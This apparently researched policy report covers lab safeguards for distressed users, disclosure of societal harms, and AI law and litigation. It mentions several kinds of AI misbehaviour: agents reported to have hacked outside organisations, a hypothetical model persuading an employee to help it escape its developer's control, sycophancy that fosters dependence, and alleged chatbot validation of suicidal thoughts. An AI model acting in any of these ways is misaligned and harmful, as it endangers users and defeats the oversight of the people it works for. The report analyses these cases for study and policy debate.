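A lab can also pass a sensitive conversation to a model that handles it better. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would send some conversations showing acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it considers more consistent in following safety rules. Some users objected when ChatGPT switched them away from the model they had chosen.

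Anthropic already uses this method for other dangers. When a request to Fable 5 in the app triggers the cyber or biology classifiers, an older Opus model answers instead, and the app tells the user which model replied. The June results suggest that routing self-harm requests to Sonnet 4.6 might also have helped outside the app, where Sonnet 4.6 scored 74% and Fable 5 scored 58%. Inside the app, it would probably have made the responses worse, since Sonnet 4.6 scored 82% and Fable 5 scored 96%.

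If routing suddenly changes the tone of a conversation, someone who has just disclosed something painful may feel rejected. A lab could test for this by checking whether people leave soon after a switch.

#### Break reminders

ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. This reminder is easy to add and lets users carry on if they want to, but OpenAI gave no evidence in its August 2025 post that people take the breaks or use ChatGPT less overall. A reminder based on session length would also miss someone who talks to ChatGPT for ten minutes at a time, thirty times a day.

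OpenAI could easily measure the reminders' effect because it already runs A/B tests. It could turn the reminders off for a random group of heavy users, leave them on for the rest, and compare the two groups' total use over the next three months. It could also ask both groups how often they see friends, since spending less time with a chatbot is only a benefit if something better replaces it.

#### Parental controls and age prediction

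In September 2025, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents see more of how their teenagers use ChatGPT and shape that use. Parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and OpenAI may alert them if it detects signs that their teenager is in acute distress. The controls work only if a parent knows about the account and connects to it, so teenagers with the least involved parents are likely to get the least protection. An alert can also do harm if the parent is the source of the distress.

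OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their accounts and behaviour, without relying on parents, and applies its teenage protections to those it thinks are under 18. Anthropic bars under-18s from its app. Users must confirm that they are adults, a classifier flags those who mention being younger, and Anthropic closes accounts that it confirms belong to minors. In December 2025, Anthropic was developing another classifier to detect subtler signs of age.

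Mistakes are unavoidable at this scale. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's 1.2 billion users are under 18, and that an age predictor identifies 90% of them but also misclassifies 5% of adults:

120 million minors × 10% missed = 12 million minors without protection

1,080 million adults × 5% = 54 million adults with restrictions they don't need

A stricter setting would protect more teenagers but also wrongly restrict more adults. Those adults can usually lift the restriction by proving their age, for instance with a selfie or an identity document, but they then have to hand over more personal information to correct the company's error. A lab could publish its error rates for both groups so that people could judge whether the balance was reasonable.

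#### Retiring a model that people love

Withdrawing a model is the strongest measure a lab can take after release, and the one most likely to hurt users directly. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were upset, some because they had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

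OpenAI had safety reasons to prefer the newer model. The company reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies and had also improved on emotional reliance and sycophancy. So the users who most wanted to keep GPT-4o may have included some of those it was putting at risk. But their grief was real, and suddenly losing the model could be dangerous for someone who relied on it as their main source of comfort.

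OpenAI removed the sycophantic update, which many users disliked, within days, but took about six months after its first attempt to remove GPT-4o for good. A model that encourages attachment gains users who will resist its removal, which is a strong reason to catch the problem before release. If a lab has to retire such a model, it could give longer notice, help users save their conversations, and check on those who seem most attached. Comparing users who lost access at different times would show how long the distress lasts.

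#### Expert advisers

Both companies take advice from specialists. In August 2025, OpenAI was working with more than 90 doctors in over 30 countries and setting up an advisory group on mental health, youth development and how people interact with computers. It announced an eight-member council on well-being that October. Anthropic works with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is gathering guidance from clinicians, researchers and people who have experienced suicidal thoughts.

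The best evidence that experts help is the improvement in ChatGPT's October 2025 update, though it is hard to say how much of that improvement they caused.

Advisers have less influence over whether a model is released. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can also only make recommendations about tracked risks, but its review is required before release. OpenAI has not described a similar requirement for its well-being council. It could ask the council to review the results on emotional reliance before each major launch, then publish the council's advice, including any it did not follow.

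## Which other societal harms do labs report on?

When developers release a model, they report most often on offensive or culturally sensitive content, but half of releases include nothing on it. They almost never report on the workers who label the model's data. Labs publish more than ever about how people use AI at work, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no threshold in their main safety frameworks for any of the harms in this section.

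### Seven kinds of impact

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, gives the most detailed count. The researchers examined the documents that developers released with 186 new models, and 248 later sources such as academic papers and leaderboards. They combined everything a developer released at launch, including blog posts, so bias results published outside the system card still counted.

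The researchers scored each release from 0 to 3 on seven subjects. A 0 meant the documents had nothing specific on the subject, a 1 meant a vague mention, a 2 meant a concrete result with little explanation, and a 3 meant enough detail to understand the result and put it in context. On bias, for example, a warning that the model may repeat stereotypes would get a 1, and a bare score on a named test would get a 2. On environmental and financial costs, naming the hardware could get a 1, because outsiders can use it to roughly estimate those costs.

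| Subject | Example | Releases with nothing on it | Results from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | Assuming that a nurse is a woman | 125 of 186 (67%) | 465 |
| Sensitive content | Hate speech, or images that offend in some cultures | 93 (50%) | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | Worse answers in Swahili than in English | 121 (65%) | 386 |
| Environmental cost | Electricity use and carbon emissions | 109 (59%) | 154 |
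| Privacy | Revealing a phone number from the training data | 154 (83%) | 162 |
| Financial cost | Spending on computing, which can shut out smaller organisations | 100 (54%) | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | Pay and conditions of people who label data | 171 (92%) | 0 |

The last column counts each model separately, so one paper can contribute many results. Across all seven subjects, developers left 873 of 1,302 possible entries empty, or about two-thirds.

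Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 for detail, compared with 2.64 for outsiders' evaluations. This comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. An outside paper on bias is in the data because it evaluates bias, and it doesn't get a zero for ignoring privacy, whereas a release gets a zero for every subject it omits. The 186 releases averaged about 0.56, and only 33% of their entries contained anything, so the average score when a developer did cover a subject was

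0.56 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 1.7

Developers are therefore less thorough than outsiders even on the subjects they cover, but much of the gap comes from saying nothing.

Outsiders can test a model for bias by asking it questions, but they can't learn from its answers how much its data labellers earned. Energy use is also hard for outsiders to measure unless they can run the model on their own hardware. Reuel and colleagues found 18 outside results on the environmental impact of Google's models and none for Anthropic's, probably because anyone can download some of Google's models, while Anthropic's run only on servers that outsiders don't control.

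### How the frontier labs scored

| Lab (releases scored) | Bias | Sensitive content | Unequal performance | Environment | Privacy | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (15) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| Meta (8) | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| OpenAI (17) | 1.47 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Microsoft (8) | 0.88 | 1.75 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Amazon (1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
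| Anthropic (9) | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| xAI (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Google had the highest overall average of any developer in the study, at 1.30 with financial cost included, but that is still closer to a vague mention than to a concrete result. Anthropic averaged 0.11 on privacy, equivalent to one vague mention in nine releases. Anthropic also publishes long system cards and detailed tests on suicide and self-harm, so a lab can report openly on some societal harms while disclosing almost nothing about others.

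These scores measure only how much a lab disclosed, so a lab could earn a 3 on bias by carefully documenting a very biased model.

### Reporting has become thinner

The table below combines the study's quarterly scores into yearly averages, weighted by the number of releases.

| Year | Releases | Bias | Environment | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
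| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

Part of this decline could come from new companies that never reported much, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent one. Google and Anthropic followed a similar pattern. The overall score rose from 0.28 to 0.66 in the third quarter of 2025, but only eleven models came out in that quarter, and the score for environmental cost fell further.

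Labs publish some information late. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published its first fairness results about a year and a half later. Until then, customers had to decide without those results whether to use the model.

### Why developers give this reporting low priority

The researchers interviewed ten people who build, evaluate or govern models, five of them at for-profit companies. One company employee said evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company played down bias because of the political climate. Another employee called the environment "a touchy subject" and thought companies reported nothing about it because they didn't want to look bad.

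Reputation also helps explain why labs give sensitive content the most attention. A screenshot of a chatbot producing hate speech can embarrass a company within hours. Few will notice if the same chatbot gives slightly worse medical advice in Bengali, although that could hurt more people.

Other obstacles are practical. Interviewees mentioned a lack of staff and good tests. One said that the emissions from a given amount of computing depend on where the data centre is, which some computing suppliers won't disclose. Companies had managed environmental reporting before, so Reuel and colleagues conclude that it declined because companies stopped giving it priority. They conclude that privacy and labour, however, lack reliable methods.

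That explanation is more convincing for privacy than for labour. It is hard to prove that a model has not memorised anyone's personal details, but a lab needs no new science to publish what its contractors pay data labellers, where the labellers live and whether they can get counselling after reading violent material. The study cites existing standards for this kind of work, including the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute. Labs that don't know what their contractors pay can make disclosure a condition of the contract.

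The interviews are better evidence of possible motives than of how common each motive is. The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts and kept them anonymous, so readers can't tell whether any of them worked at a frontier lab.

### What the count leaves out

Only 61 of the 186 releases came from the seven companies in the table of lab scores. The rest came from nearly 50 other developers, including universities and small start-ups, so the 92% figure for labour describes the whole field, not the frontier labs in particular. The study also ends in 2025, so it excludes the labs' 2026 models.

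Reuel and colleagues excluded effects that depend on how people use a model, such as changes in trust, inequality or employment, so their study doesn't cover emotional dependence either. They also did not judge the quality of the tests that developers reported. Their scoring was fairly consistent, as two people who independently scored the same item gave it the same score 85% of the time.

### Environment and privacy in the Transparency Index

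A second source of evidence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. In the most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 13 companies averaged 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, Anthropic in the mid-forties, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14.

The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers made the index stricter and fewer companies cooperated. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 questions and left only nine unchanged. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, and Anthropic was among those that did not submit one. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the energy use and carbon emissions of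 its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

Ten of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, disclosed none of the main facts about the environmental impact of building their leading models. Google's score of 1.13 in the other study is consistent with this, because it averages 15 releases over several years, while Wan and colleagues looked only at Gemini 2.5.

Meta estimated that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tons of greenhouse gases, based on the local electricity supply. It also reported a "market-based" total of zero, because it matches its electricity use with clean energy. Both numbers can be correct under their own accounting rules, but comparing Meta's zero with another company's local figure would be misleading. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies, found in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* that providers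 report environmental impacts in different ways, and it called standards crucial.

Some companies instead publish the impact of an average exchange with their chatbot. This is useful to someone wondering whether to ask a question, but it doesn't give the total. Suppose that an average prompt uses 0.3 watt-hours of electricity, an invented figure:

1 billion prompts a day × 0.3 watt-hours = 300 megawatt-hours a day

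10 billion prompts a day × 0.3 watt-hours = 3,000 megawatt-hours a day

A town deciding whether to accept a data centre needs to know the total environmental impact, but Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its leading model.

On privacy, the index found that the policies of Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI did not explain whether or how the company would remove a user's data from its training data after a deletion request. Anthropic's policy left unclear how a request would affect models still in training or planned for the future. OpenAI's policy was clear enough to earn the point.

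### What labs publish about work and jobs

Frontier labs have become more open about how people use their models. Anthropic has published an analysis of a million conversations with Claude and reports on the economic tasks people use it for. OpenAI also publishes figures on what ChatGPT users discuss. Wan and colleagues called Anthropic a leader in this area and gave it three out of five points on usage data, compared with one for OpenAI and none for Google.

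Partnership on AI concluded that the public now has more information than ever on AI use and its possible effects on the labour market, but still doesn't know how common harms are. Its review covered more than 150 documents on 13 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). Providers had warned of risks to entry-level workers and of changes in the skills that employers want, but none had published research on the abuse of data workers or on how companies recruit them.

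Usage data alone can't show whether people are losing their jobs to AI. If 5% of work conversations are about writing advertisements, the users may be copywriters who now work faster, or managers who no longer hire copywriters. The logs could look almost the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need to compare usage by occupation and region with payrolls or job advertisements. Labs could make this easier by publishing the same usage breakdown at regular intervals, including for business customers, whose use of AI is probably more relevant to employment than students' use.

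### Does any of this affect a release?

No lab appears to have held back a model because of its results on bias, privacy, environmental impact, labour or jobs. When labs publish test results on these subjects, they don't state a pass mark, just as they don't for sycophancy scores. Anthropic's economic reports and OpenAI's usage figures describe models already in use, so they could at most influence the next release.

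For several of these harms, a release threshold would come at the wrong time. By the time a lab writes a system card, it has already used the electricity for training, and workers have labelled the data. A limit on emissions would have to apply before a training run, and a minimum wage for data workers before the lab signs a contract. Effects on jobs come after release, and if one lab delayed its model, employers could buy a rival's.

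Bias, unequal performance and privacy are better suited to a threshold because a lab can test for them in a finished model. For example, it could plant a thousand fictional phone numbers in the training data, try to extract them before launch, and promise not to release the model if it extracted more than a stated number. It could also set a maximum gap between the model's accuracy in English and in other widely spoken languages.

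A lab would have to set such limits together, because fixing one problem can worsen another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which improving privacy reduced fairness. One likely reason is that some privacy methods add random noise during training, which hides individuals but also obscures patterns in small groups' data. The same report found no agreed framework for handling these trade-offs and no standardised data for tracking fairness or privacy over time, so a lab would have to choose its own tests.

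## What does the law require of labs on these harms?

Laws on frontier models cover few of the harms that labs leave out of their safety frameworks. The European Union requires labs to assess harmful manipulation, but California's law, which New York has largely followed, covers only a few kinds of disaster. Laws on chatbot products apply more directly to everyday use, and mostly require crisis referrals and reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Lawsuits can cover more harms than these laws do, because a single death can be enough for a claim, but no court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI is liable for a death.

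### Two kinds of law

Frontier-model laws apply to companies that develop very capable models, and mainly govern how those companies assess and report large-scale risks. Product laws apply to whoever offers a chatbot to the public. OpenAI falls under both kinds because it trains its own models and runs ChatGPT. A start-up that builds a companion app on Claude would normally fall only under the product laws.

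| Law | In force | Societal harms it reaches | Maximum fine or damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: duties for the most capable models | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Harmful manipulation, and possibly others | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Almost none | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Almost none | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
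| EU AI Act: ban on manipulative systems | February 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Manipulation that causes significant harm | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Suicide and self-harm, with extra rules for minors | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York companion law | November 2025 | Suicide and self-harm | $15,000 a day |

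A company with a turnover of €20 billion would face maximum EU fines of €600 million for breaking the frontier-model rules and €1.4 billion for a banned system. New York's daily penalty would total about $5.5 million over a full year.

### The EU's code for frontier models

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for doing this. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act in some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Microsoft also signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* reported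 Meta's refusal to sign. Meta argued that the rules stifle innovation.

Every signatory to the code must assess four specified risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This description would cover a chatbot set up to steer millions of voters, but probably not one that left its users isolated without anybody intending it.

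#### Could dependence count as a systemic risk?

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. The code's examples include risks to public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes, which are most of the harms that labs leave out of their own frameworks. To qualify, a risk needs three essential characteristics:

- **It is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.** This is the main obstacle for dependence, which is older than today's models. A regulator could reply that memory and a realistic voice have made the risk far greater.
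- **It has a significant impact on the EU market**, either through the model's reach or through effects on health, safety, rights or society. Dependence on a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could meet this.
- **It can spread at scale.** Dependence clearly can, because one model talks to all of those users.

The code also lists speed and irreversibility, but only as "contributing" characteristics, so a slow harm that a lab could remedy can still qualify. OpenAI's own five criteria would exclude such a harm.

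If a lab did identify dependence as a systemic risk, it would have to test for it with state-of-the-art methods, estimate how likely and how severe the harm was, and decide in advance what level was acceptable. It would also have to monitor the model after release and give independent evaluators free access to it. These duties apply only if the lab identifies the risk, but the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, could dispute a decision to leave it out.

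The code's rules on serious incidents apply to much smaller harms. If a signatory has good reason to suspect that its model led to someone's death, even indirectly, it must send the AI Office a first report within 10 days. For serious harm to a person's physical or mental health, it has 15 days. A single suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot could therefore require a report, even if the lab had never treated mental health as a systemic risk.

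#### Enforcement so far

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over frontier models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model and require a company to reduce a risk. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the office can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, though it prefers to begin with technical talks. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

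The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. The office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover incidents during testing because it exempts research.

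Manipulation has received less public attention than these break-ins. The European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific advisers on 9 October to discuss loss of control, model monitoring and AI that improves itself. The Commission's AI Office also has limited staff. About 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety in June, according to the title of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and they have to cover all the systemic risks of every frontier lab. No fine appears to have followed so far.

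### What counts as a catastrophe in American law

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

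Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk has to meet three conditions together:

1. The model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
2. The harm would arise from a single incident.
3. In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to murder, assault, extortion or theft.

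Harm from emotional dependence ordinarily fails the second condition, because each injury is a separate incident. If a faulty update reached every user on the same day and led to 60 suicides within a week, a lawyer could argue that the update was a single incident. But the harm would probably still fail the third condition, because California treats encouraging a suicide as a separate crime from murder, and SB 53 doesn't list it.

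Persuasion comes closer to qualifying under SB 53. The conduct the law lists includes theft by false pretences, so a model that ran a $1 billion investment fraud without supervision could qualify if the state treated the whole fraud as one incident. A model that talked an employee into helping it escape its developer's control could also qualify if enough deaths or property losses followed. Swinging an election would not qualify by itself, because it involves no deaths, no lost property and none of the listed conduct.

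New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Amendments agreed when the governor signed it in December 2025 brought it close to California's law, so it covers dependence no better than California's does. The main difference is a shorter reporting deadline, as developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes it as similar to the other two. If its definition of catastrophic risk follows California's, dependence and most persuasion will fall outside it for the same reasons. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) identifies one important addition, an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028. An auditor might find that a lab had ignored its own framework,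 but would have less reason to examine a harm the framework doesn't mention.

### Laws on companion chatbots

California and New York both regulate companion chatbots, but they define them differently. New York's definition covers a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that recalls that a user's mother is ill and asks how the user is coping would probably fit, but one that discusses feelings only when the user raises them might not.

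California's SB 243 applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts tools such as customer-service bots. ChatGPT and Claude plausibly fall within this broader definition, although their makers could argue that both products are general assistants.

| | California SB 243 | New York companion law |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol for preventing harmful content and referring users to crisis services | A protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services |
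| Telling users they are talking to AI | When a reasonable person might be misled, and always for known minors | At the start, and every three hours in a continuing conversation |
| Extra rules for known minors | A reminder to take a break at least every three hours, and measures against sexually explicit content | None |
| Reporting | Yearly, from July 2027 | None |
| Who can enforce it | Anyone injured by a violation | The state attorney general |

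The three-hour reminders are a weak defence against dependence because, like ChatGPT's break reminders, they miss people who chat often but briefly. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to prevent chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps people playing slot machines. Legislators removed that provision before the bill passed.

The yearly reports that California requires will contain some of the first compulsory statistics on these harms, including how many crisis referrals each company made. That number will be hard to interpret by itself. A company could report fewer referrals because fewer of its users were in crisis, or because its detector missed more of those who were.

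Washington State's HB 2225 goes further on attachment. Legislators passed it in 2026, and from January 2027 it will prohibit companion chatbots from using manipulative techniques to keep minors engaged. Its examples include excessive praise meant to foster attachment, and expressions of loneliness or guilt when a young user tries to leave. This comes close to banning sycophancy and engineered dependence by name, but only for minors.

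In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law covers chatbots that companies present as therapy, so it does little to protect people who use a general-purpose chatbot as a therapist.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

The AI Act also bans some products, whether or not they run on a frontier model. A company may not offer a system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. This ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

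The bans are more relevant to dependence than any of the frontier-model laws. Distorting behaviour can be either the system's aim or its effect, so regulators don't need to prove that the company wanted to hurt anyone. Under the Act's introductory text, the significant harm from exploiting vulnerable people may also accumulate over time, and the bans set no minimum number of victims.

The ban would probably cover a companion app that made lonely users feel guilty whenever they tried to log off. Accidental sycophancy is a harder case. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o distorted some people's judgement, but the company could argue that it had trained the model on user ratings without choosing a manipulative technique. A regulator might find that argument less convincing if a lab kept such a model in use after discovering the problem.

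Enforcement of the bans began in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and national authorities handle most others. A companion app built on another company's model could therefore face a different regulator from ChatGPT for the same conduct. Chatbots must now also tell people in the EU that they are talking to AI, and users can report suspected violations to the AI Office through an online complaint tool.

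### The US Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American law against unfair and deceptive business practices. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not Anthropic, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It also asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, and how they make money from users' engagement. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

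A second FTC inquiry, in 2026, is more serious for the labs. CBS News (October 2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency was investigating possible consumer-protection violations and wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios (October 2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The inquiry does not appear to have led to a case against either lab so far.

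### Lawsuits over deaths

The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT told Adam his suicidal thoughts were valid and later gave him information about methods.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Its court filing attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorised use" of the product (PC Gamer, *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing disturbing and said Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management (2025)).

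In early 2026, a California judge coordinated *Raine* with similar suits so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported 12 cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13, including one over a murder-suicide. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs' motion discussed eight of the cases, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Other plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced their delusions or worsened their mental health. Tech Justice Law, a group that represents plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the coordinated cases arise from GPT-4o.

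Progress since then has been procedural. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Tech Justice Law expects its new suits from October to join the proceeding. One of them concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

Other suits test how far the same arguments extend. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow responds that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).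 In a separate case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

| Case | Latest known stage |
|---|---|
| *Raine* and the coordinated ChatGPT cases | Before trial, with no ruling on liability |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida | Settled before a ruling on the merits |
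| Florida State University shooting | The two sides are disputing OpenAI's request for dismissal |
| Epilepsy death | Newly filed in October 2026 |
| Suits by Florida and eight other states | Filed in June and October 2026 |

#### What the families have to prove

Most of these plaintiffs rely on product liability, the law under which people sue over faulty brakes or unsafe medicines. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product. In *Garcia*, a federal judge let claims over design and missing warnings proceed, but the case settled before a decision on their merits. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* noted in early 2026 that the court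 in *Raine* had not yet resolved duty, defect or causation.

Causation may be the hardest of the three. In cases about toxic chemicals, courts sometimes use statistics to estimate the chance that an exposure caused a particular person's illness:

chance of causation = (r − 1) ÷ r

Here r is the risk among people exposed divided by the risk among similar people who weren't. A civil plaintiff usually has to show that causation is more likely than not, so r has to be above 2. If a chatbot raised the rate of grave injury from 100 to 101 per million users, r would be 1.01, and the chance that the chatbot caused a particular user's injury would be only about 1%. If it doubled the rate among its most vulnerable users, the chance for an injured user in that group would be exactly 50%, still just short of the standard.

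Statistics alone would therefore rarely win such a case. But these families have a dated transcript of the person's conversations with the product, and few victims of a chemical have comparable evidence. A jury can read the transcript and judge whether the product pushed the person towards suicide. Harm without an incriminating transcript, such as slowly losing touch with friends, would be much harder to take to court.

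Plaintiffs in Europe may soon find this easier. In *AI Product Liability* (2026), K&L Gates expects the EU's revised product liability directive to reinforce the American trend. The directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and allows compensation for medically recognised psychological harm.

### The states' case against OpenAI

The attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. Their legal theory differs from the families'. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The eight complaints share long passages but are before separate state courts, so the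 judges could reach different conclusions.

The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. They also allege that the company gathered children's data without proper consent, that some guardrails are easy to bypass, and that it rushed out models with too little safety testing. These allegations have not yet been tested at trial.

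A case about false promises avoids part of the problem of proving causation, because the states can focus on what OpenAI knew and what it told customers. It also covers harms that no frontier-model law defines as catastrophic. However, a company could respond by promising less instead of making its products safer.

### Has the law changed what labs write?

The law's clearest effect is on manipulation, which returned to OpenAI's policies only in the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI says it designed that document to meet "baseline legal requirements", including the California law and the EU code. OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in the accompanying announcement, so the law has changed what the company reports more than it has changed which risks the company itself ranks as most serious.

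The new document's wording also suggests that OpenAI wrote it more to comply with the code than out of conviction. For weapons and cyberattacks, OpenAI repeats the code's definitions almost word for word. Its definition of manipulation is narrower than the code's, leaving out the distortion of beliefs, personalised targeting and influence over several turns of conversation. The code requires measurable risk tiers for all four specified risks, but the public framework has none for manipulation. The unredacted version that signatories must give the AI Office may contain them. If it doesn't, OpenAI appears to fall short of this requirement.

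OpenAI's legal framework lists only the four risks that the code specifies, although the code also gives public mental health as an example of what signatories should consider. Adding emotional dependence to the specified list would therefore probably do more to get labs to assess it than the current open-ended duty does.

The timing suggests that lawsuits have had some influence on products. OpenAI launched parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, but it also faced press coverage and political pressure, and had probably begun some of the work earlier. The suits have not led it to publish a pass mark for its tests on self-harm or emotional reliance.

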